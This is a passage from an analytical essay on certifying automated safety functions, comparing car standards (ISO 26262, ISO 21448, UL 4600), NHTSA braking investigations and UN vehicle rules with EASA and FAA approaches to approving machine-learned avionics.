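Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a motorway for no reason. The engineers give it the highest ratings for severity (S3) and exposure (E4), so the required safety integrity level depends only on controllability.

| Controllability | People expected to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |
| C2 | 90% or more | ASIL C |
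| C1 | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C0 | Controllable in general | Ordinary quality management |

Full credit for pilot action in aviation assumes that the crew always succeed, whereas ISO 26262 rates drivers' ability to control a hazard separately and, except at C0, allows for some drivers to fail. Moving from C3 to C2 lowers the requirement by one level and raises the standard's suggested limit for random hardware failures from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is consistent with drivers failing at most one time in ten (10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸). By contrast, Boeing's rating of MCAS as major rather than catastrophic raised the permitted failure rate ten thousandfold.

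A wrong rating therefore does less damage. If half of all drivers failed to control a fault rated C2, the rate of harm would be five times what the rating implied. Engineers can also test the ratings more easily. To show 90 per cent controllability with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer needs 29 unprepared drivers in a row to cope. Showing 99 per cent controllability with the same confidence takes 299. Demonstrating the pilot reliability needed in the earlier single-sensor example would have taken about 30,000 crews.

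The evidence for controllability is often thin. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) calls controllability the critical factor in the rating but finds the standard unclear on how to build the evidence for it. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that engineers have to make many assumptions even with the standard's examples. The 90 per cent threshold is also lenient for a large fleet. If a million cars were each driven 400 hours a year, with dangerous failures at 10⁻⁷ per hour, there would be 40 such failures a year, and drivers could fail to control four of them.

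### Functions that work as designed

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but Uber's system reported none in Tempe. Its sensors detected the pedestrian, and its software followed its design. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. It applies when a function is dangerous because its specification is incomplete or its sensors and algorithms are inadequate for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

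Developers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the automated function. They classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They address known hazards by improving the function, restricting where it operates or changing what the driver has to do, and they test widely to find unknown ones. Finally, they must show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they have set and justified.

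In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew this happened because its operators regularly encountered jaywalkers and trained for them. It was also foreseeable that an operator would be distracted by a phone. Applying ISO 21448 would have required Uber to address both problems before relying on operators to compensate for the system's limitations with jaywalkers.

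Unknown hazards are harder to assess because nobody can count those still undiscovered. Uber's fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a serious crash, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that such crashes happened less than about once in 17,000 trips. Human operators were also supervising the cars, so the trips provided even weaker evidence about the software alone.

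### Defending a claim about human supervision

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for judging the safety of autonomous vehicles, mainly those that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case. A developer who relies on a person for part of the safety task must justify this in the safety case like any other claim, and cannot assume that a trained, attentive human is present.

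For the Tempe tests, such a case would have needed at least five claims:

| Claim | Evidence before the crash |
|---|---|
| The operator is watching the road | Weak: 18 phone violations, few camera checks |
| The operator can tell when the system will not respond | None from the car until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Enough time remains to act | Yes for an attentive operator who did not wait for the system; no for one who relied on the alert |
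| The operator knows what to do | Fairly good: classroom, track and road training |
| Something else protects people if the operator fails | Weak: factory braking off, second operator removed |

UL 4600 also requires developers to keep measuring whether their claims hold once vehicles are on the road. Under that requirement, each phone violation would have counted as evidence against the first claim, as well as a disciplinary matter.

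The same problem arises with ordinary drivers. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* examines two collisions in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Shepardson reports that the 2024 crashes killed three people and that neither driver tried to brake. The NTSB found that Ford's driver monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction, and that drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. As in Tempe, the design let people disable a backup when the driver was least likely to be paying attention.

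### Unexpected braking in Teslas

In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Teslas that braked for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the investigation, which had grown to cover 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, on 29 June 2026. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

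The braking happened only with cruise control or a more advanced assistance system switched on. Drivers therefore knew that a function was controlling their speed, but they could not see what had triggered the braking. It was separate from the cars' automatic emergency braking, which gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's change in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

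NHTSA had about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, and none involved a collision. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, which overrode the braking. If each report described one event, the chance of a crash per event was below about 1 in 8,600, at 95 per cent confidence. This is good evidence that drivers can control this fault, and far more than a manufacturer could get from a simulator. It applies only to brief braking that leaves the car in its lane, and the outcome also depended on how closely other cars were following. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

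Honda's automatic emergency braking is closer to a background function, because it is meant to act without the driver's command. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA had extended its investigation of unexpected braking to about 3 million Hondas, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. NHTSA said many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records the same explanations in a second investigation, covering about 295,000 Hondas and three alleged crashes. These are allegations rather than findings, but they show that owners can struggle to prove a function acted wrongly when no fault can be found afterward.

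### Untrained drivers and self-certification

A pilot must qualify on each aircraft type, whereas a driver can rent an unfamiliar car and leave within minutes. Nobody checks that the driver has read the manual, and a second owner may not have one. A carmaker therefore cannot use training to make up for a weak assumption about how drivers will react, as the FAA did when it required simulator sessions for the MAX. However, drivers already know how to use the brake and accelerator, and a car that stops is usually safer than one that keeps moving, although not in a fast lane.

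Carmakers in the United States also face less scrutiny before a sale. They certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe. Those standards barely cover many automated functions. In 2019 the NTSB noted that NHTSA had set no mandatory standards for collision warning, automatic emergency braking or automated driving. NHTSA adopted a rule on emergency braking in 2024, but Shepardson reports that, after the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB still criticised the lack of regulation of driver assistance. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary in the United States, so a manufacturer's controllability rating may never reach a regulator, whereas the FAA had received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment.

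### The UN rules

Many other countries approve vehicle types before sale, using regulations agreed at a United Nations forum in Geneva. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. These systems must monitor whether the driver is engaged and issue escalating warnings if not. Regulation 157, from 2021, covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver may stop watching the road. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system keeps driving, normally for at least ten seconds, before starting a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop.

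On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. Countries that recognise one another's approvals can use a new UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. A Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, which must put it into national law before it becomes binding.

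According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor vehicles after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the text sets no single performance threshold. The lack of a fixed threshold suits a technology whose hazards vary with the road and the weather, but much then depends on whether the authority can recognise a weak safety case.

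The new rules do not cover assisted driving, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes. Systems that still depend on a driver remain under separate rules, while manufacturers of fully automated cars must show that the system can do the whole driving task safely.

### Functions that change overnight

A carmaker can change a background function in thousands of parked cars within hours, which can speed up fixes. Tesla released its braking updates within weeks of the start of NHTSA's investigation, whereas airlines have until 2029 to fit the latest enhancements to existing 737 MAXs. Updates can introduce faults just as quickly. In October 2021 Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars because new software could trigger false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking.

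An update can also weaken the evidence about drivers. A controllability test measures how people responded to one version, and experienced owners have learned what that version does. If an update makes the car brake earlier or changes which sensors it uses, both the test and the owners' experience may be out of date. Boeing's assessment of the high-speed version of MCAS similarly became out of date when the company extended the system to low speeds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* covers alterations to existing systems, so engineers following it have to consider whether the old ratings still hold.

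UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates. They must work out whether an update affects any approved system, obtain further approval if it does, and tell the user what has changed. In the United States, a manufacturer needs no approval before sending an update, and NHTSA may have to judge afterwards whether it worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, and supplied the remedy as a software update. NHTSA had investigated and found that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. When it closed that investigation, it opened another to check whether the update had solved the problem.

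## Background functions built with machine learning

Investigators were able to trace the sudden drop of Qantas flight 72 to a gap at the end of a 1.2-second holding period because engineers had written the algorithm and could explain why they chose that figure. In *machine learning*, engineers supply examples instead of writing the rule, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the examples closely enough. Many such models are *neural networks*, which chain simple calculations controlled by thousands or millions of these adjustable numbers, called *weights*.

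Boeing could have explained in one sentence of its manual when MCAS would act, although it did not. If a manufacturer replaced the formula in MCAS with a neural network trained on simulated flights near a stall, the network might use twenty inputs, and the conditions in which it acted might have no short description. The pilots would not know when to expect it to act, and the engineers reviewing it might not know either.

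### What reviewers can no longer trace

Software standards such as DO-178C rely on reviewers being able to trace each written requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this tracing fails for a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and reading the weights reveals almost nothing about what the network will do.

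Code coverage, an important check on testing, also fails for neural networks. For conventional software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run, and any part the tests miss may contain a function that nobody asked for. In a neural network, every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

A trained network responds consistently to similar inputs if nobody changes its weights, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. But engineers often have to run it to find out what it will do, and they cannot run it on every possible input.

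Developers usually describe a model by its accuracy, which is a poor guide to its safety. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets 99.9 per cent of them right. Of its 36,000 decisions an hour, 36 are wrong. The limit for a major failure condition is one failure per 100,000 hours. Most of the wrong decisions may be harmless, and other software may filter out brief errors. But errors tend to come in runs because consecutive inputs are similar, and a filter that removes an isolated error will let a long run through. Engineers need to know which errors matter and how long they last before they can convert accuracy into a failure rate.

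### Learning assurance

EASA moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. It calls this *learning assurance*, which the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning defines as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also *generalise*, meaning it works on new data, and be *robust*, meaning it keeps working in all foreseeable conditions, including when its inputs are slightly disturbed.

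Conventional development follows a V-shaped plan, with requirements going down one side and the matching checks coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. In the first V, developers collect and check the data, train the model and test it on data kept out of the training set. In the second, they install the trained model on the aircraft's computers and check that it still behaves as it did in training. This check is necessary because developers train models on powerful machines with software that may not suit an aircraft, and small numerical differences can change the result.

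One of EASA's objectives is to establish a *generalisation bound*, a calculated limit on how badly the model could perform on new data. Testing alone gives only weak bounds. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a dangerous error occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of representative operation without such an error. The catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require about three billion hours. EASA concedes that some of its objectives may not be achievable with current technology.

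*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Such a proof holds for every input in a stated region, which no finite set of tests can achieve. But someone has to think of the property first. A proof that the imaginary MCAS network never moves the stabilizer more than 2.5 degrees in one command would not cover a second command, and the original MCAS also stayed within that limit.

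### The operational design domain

Reviewers cannot trace each output to a requirement, so EASA wants them to know at least the conditions for which the developers built and tested the model, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). For an aircraft function, these might be ranges of speed, altitude, weight and weather. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog's guide to EASA's latest draft, describes the domain as a "proxy" for the missing traceability.

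Applicants must show that they have left no dangerous gaps in their coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If engineers split each input into ten intervals, five inputs make 100,000 boxes, and at a thousand tests a second they could test each box once in under two minutes. Ten inputs make ten billion boxes, which would take about 116 days. Twenty inputs would take about three billion years, and one test per box still would not show how the model behaves in the rest of the box.

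A declared domain also gives little protection against a false reading that looks normal. The sensors on the Lufthansa A321 froze at 4.5 degrees, an ordinary angle of attack. If the domain had set a separate range for each input, that value would have stayed within it throughout the descent. Engineers could define the domain by combinations of inputs, so that a falling nose with an unchanging angle of attack counts as outside it. They would first have to recognise that this combination matters.

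### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines *explainability* as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two kinds by audience.

*Development explainability* serves engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators. They want to know how inputs relate to outputs, where the model performs badly and what bias the data may have introduced. For image-based models, one technique is a heatmap, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Engineers can use it to find that a model relies on the wrong features, but not to predict the model's output for the next picture. EASA also wants systems to record data for monitoring in service and for investigations. Investigators of the MAX accidents could match the recorded stabilizer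 movements to known software rules. With a learned function, they would need its recorded inputs and the exact version of the model to rerun it.

*Operational explainability* gives pilots and other users enough information to anticipate what the system will do and understand its actions. This suits a system that gives advice, because the pilot can read the reason before accepting the advice. A damper or a stall-handling function acts before a pilot could read anything, so a useful explanation has to come earlier, in training and manuals.

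A manual can state a network's limits truthfully, even if nobody can fully describe what the network does within them, provided that conventional software sets those limits. A manufacturer could allow the imaginary MCAS network to act only with the flaps up, cap its total movement of the stabiliser and let the pilot's trim switches shut it off. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) mentions a similar arrangement, in which monitors developed by traditional methods limit the behaviour of the overall system.

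### EASA's levels of authority

EASA also classifies systems by how much they do and how much a person supervises them. Its 2024 paper had three levels, each divided into two parts, and its newer documents add a Level 0 below these. The last column of the table shows how the levels apply to a machine-learned function that moves the stabilizer without notifying the pilot on board.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Does the silent function fit? |
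|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it, and it has no link to decisions | No, because it moves a control |
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Decides and acts | No |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts | No |
| 2A | Cooperates by selecting and carrying out actions towards the person's goal | Directs, oversees and can override at any time | Only if the pilot can actually oversee it |
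| 2B | Collaborates with the person on a shared goal | Oversees and can override at any time | Only if the pilot can actually oversee it |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Safeguards it remotely and steps in when alerted | Partly, if it gives an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | Nothing | Closest in practice, but the pilot is still flying the aircraft |

A learned component that controls nothing itself could be classed as Level 0 even though its output affects the flight. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), for example, describes a learned estimator of a helicopter's weight that is under development. An estimate that only goes into a maintenance record does not affect decisions in flight. But if a conventional flight control function used the estimate to set its limits, a wrong value could change how the aircraft responded,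 and the pilot would have no way to tell. An authority should therefore trace every use of the estimate before accepting Level 0.

A function that moves a control is harder to classify. An applicant could argue for Level 2 because the pilot has a switch that overrides it. The original MCAS would have met that condition, since the trim and cutout switches both worked. But Level 2 also assumes full oversight by the user, and the first MAX pilots could not oversee a function they had never heard of. In practice, such a function acts unsupervised, as at Level 3B, even though its safety assessment relies on a pilot, as at Level 2.

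It would be safer to classify the function by the oversight its maker can demonstrate. If tests with unprepared crews show that pilots notice the function acting and can stop it, Level 2 is fair. If not, the authority could treat the function as Level 3B and give no credit for the pilot's response. That would be a heavy burden on the maker of a learned yaw damper that can move the rudder only a few degrees, so the authority would also need to consider how much harm the function could do.

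Manufacturers have a reason to prefer Level 2, because EASA's proposed rules cover only Levels 1 and 2, and approval at the higher levels may be many years away. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a Spanish flight school says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a 3B system before 2050.

### The ban on the most critical functions

In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples with known answers, only in components below development assurance levels A and B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. For unsupervised learning, where the examples have no answers attached, it would accept only Level D. It also ruled out lowering the level of an item inside a learned component, a reduction sometimes allowed in conventional designs because of the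 protection around them. EASA explained that it had little in-service experience and that some of the hardest objectives still lacked an accepted means of compliance.

The later documents are less clear. The November 2025 proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone regulation site 120magl. If the summary is exact, this limit is looser than the one from 2024, because it would allow systems whose failure could be hazardous, which call for Level B. EASA told Halldale only that it was "initially limiting the criticality level".

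On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* does not report whether the draft keeps the exclusion of A and B, but it describes a new way to lower an assurance level. An applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one level, but not for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. A governance board at EASA would judge each case.

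EASA's limit on machine learning, wherever the agency sets it, depends on a function's hazard grade, and that grade may depend on assumptions about the pilot. Boeing graded MCAS as major in normal flight, which would have put a machine-learned version at Level C, within EASA's 2024 limit, but its hazardous grade for more extreme flight would have put the same function at Level B and excluded it. A function graded major in all conditions would be permitted, even if avoiding a catastrophe depended entirely on an untested assumption about the crew.

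### The 2025 proposal and the EU AI Act

The concept papers are not law, but EASA has been able to apply them to individual projects since its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) set a special condition for applicants who wanted to use neural networks. The condition required them to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper, because the existing rules for small aeroplanes did not deal adequately with explainability.

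NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment published on 10 November 2025, is the first step towards general rules. Comments closed on 10 February 2026. It was still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described it to a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. This is a large job because the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend.

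According to 120magl's summary, the proposal's section on human-centred design would require operational explainability and situational awareness shared by person and system. It also covers how the two divide tasks as conditions change and how they handle errors. Shared awareness seems particularly hard to achieve with a silent function, because the system does not show the pilot what it is doing.

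The proposal also bars systems that keep learning in flight. Developers must retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. This keeps every aircraft on a known version, but the change is harder to check than one to ordinary software. An engineer who corrects a line of code can look for everything that depends on it, whereas retraining a network to fix one fault may alter its behaviour anywhere.

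Much of this comes from the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and override or stop the system. Article 14 affects aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends Europe's basic aviation law so that the authorities take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

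The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type of system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. When aircraft makers must comply depends on EASA's own rules, not on these dates. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, puts the rulemaking in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

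Proposed Issue 03 offers two ways to satisfy Article 14 at Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system gives an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors instead, emulating a human overseer. Delegated oversight is similar to a run-time monitor and has the advantage of not relying on anyone's attention. It is doubtful that this counts as human oversight, because Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons, but a manufacturer could at least test such a monitor thoroughly.

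### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its AI safety roadmap, published in 2024, sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. The FAA wants to use existing safety requirements where it can, and to treat AI as a tool, not a human. EASA, by contrast, refers to human-AI teams. Calling a background function a teammate can suggest that the software is aware of the pilot when it is not, and can make it unclear who is responsible when it goes wrong.

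The roadmap distinguishes *learned* systems, whose models stay fixed after approval, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA will start with learned ones in less critical roles. In this it agrees with EASA, though the two want different evidence. EASA sets objectives for the whole process of developing a model. The FAA is more interested in the finished product and has listed six characteristics for applicants to turn into requirements, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues:

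1. Precision, or how closely the outputs match those in the data.
2. Behaviour, both inside the design domain and outside it.
3. Expected error when the model meets new inputs.
4. Confidence in the output, as a statistical measure.
5. Sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
6. Completeness of the data across all valid inputs.

On the second item, the FAA treats outputs inside the domain as intended behaviour and outputs outside it as unintended. This definition of unintended behaviour is narrower than a pilot's would be. If the hypothetical MCAS network pushed the nose down in response to a false but plausible reading, the input would be inside the domain, so the FAA would class the command as intended.

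SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, are writing a joint standard with participation from the FAA and EASA. Its SAE number is ARP6983 and its EUROCAE number is ED-324. It uses the W-shaped plan and connects it to the existing standards for systems, software and electronic hardware. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on what to require at Levels A and B. The group was aiming to publish in mid-2026, but *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, from August 2026, still cites the 2025 consultation draft.

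EASA worries that the draft standard may come too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA's concern has some merit, because programmers can meet every DO-178C objective and still deliver a dangerous function. But checking only the finished model also has a weakness, because nobody can test a large network on every input. A reviewer who knows what data the network was trained on has a better idea of where to look for problems.

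### A neural network that passed

The clearest example of a learned function getting through the American certification process is a small Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company replaced a conventional algorithm, which needed a lot of computing power, with a compact neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company and the FAA agreed on a way to approve it.

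Collins first submitted a white paper covering the network's structure, intended use and design domain, the data and how the company had collected it, the training, and test results against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then worked out in an issue paper how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA approved the issue paper for several of its equipment standards. Although the network was only one component of a larger system, the FAA did not relax the requirements for it.

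This was a modest step, because the function is at Level D, the level for minor failures. A Level C function, such as one whose failure is rated as severe as MCAS's was in normal flight, must meet a failure limit a hundred times stricter and more than twice as many DO-178C objectives.

The network was easier to approve than a background function would be because the pilot sees its recommendation, has time to think about it and can ignore it. A bad recommendation might waste fuel, but it does not move a control. Engineers can also compare the network's outputs with those of the algorithm it replaced. The project shows that the FAA can approve a neural network under its existing process, but it doesn't show how pilots would cope with one that acts without their knowledge.

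### Too strict or too trusting

Some of the criticism is about cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that companies are assessing whether complying with EASA's proposal could slow development or put them at a disadvantage. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry more about having two sets of rules. They argue that if the FAA and EASA do not agree on a common process, the cost of certifying everything twice would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. All three work for manufacturers, which would bear that cost, but passengers would also lose any safety benefit.

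A better argument against strict limits is that they keep learned functions out of the uses where they could save the most lives. Envelope protection and automatic ground collision avoidance both need considerable authority over the controls, and both have prevented crashes. If regulators had refused to consider such functions because a failure could be catastrophic, more people might have died. EASA's idea of giving credit for a net safety benefit partly answers this objection. But those older systems run on rules that engineers wrote and could examine, and regulators still need to know how a system fails even if its developer estimates that it will save lives.

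Pilots' organisations think the rules may allow too much. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could seem to grant AI even limited operational authority. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand how they reach their outputs, and points out that a system may go wrong at the edge of its design domain without alerting the user. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that the association and the international pilots' federation have taken a joint position in favour of human control.

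The association has an interest in keeping pilots in charge, but its last point is serious for background functions. Its remedy, making the pilot the sole decision-maker, is less convincing. It would rule out yaw dampers if regulators applied it literally, and it relies on the pilot to catch the errors that the association says a system may not reveal.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) likewise expects people to monitor AI and temper its outputs for some time to come, because of the technology's known weaknesses. Experiments on conventional cockpits give little reason to expect they will do this well, since experienced pilots often missed mode changes shown on their displays. EASA accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

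An applicant could answer the question with an expert's opinion, as manufacturers have done before, but a test would be more convincing. It could resemble the controllability tests for cars. For example, 299 unprepared crews in a row could be required to notice a learned function misbehaving and stop it. Such a test would be expensive, and the result would apply to only one version of the model. After retraining, the manufacturer would have to repeat the test or show that the function still misbehaves in ways that crews can recognise.
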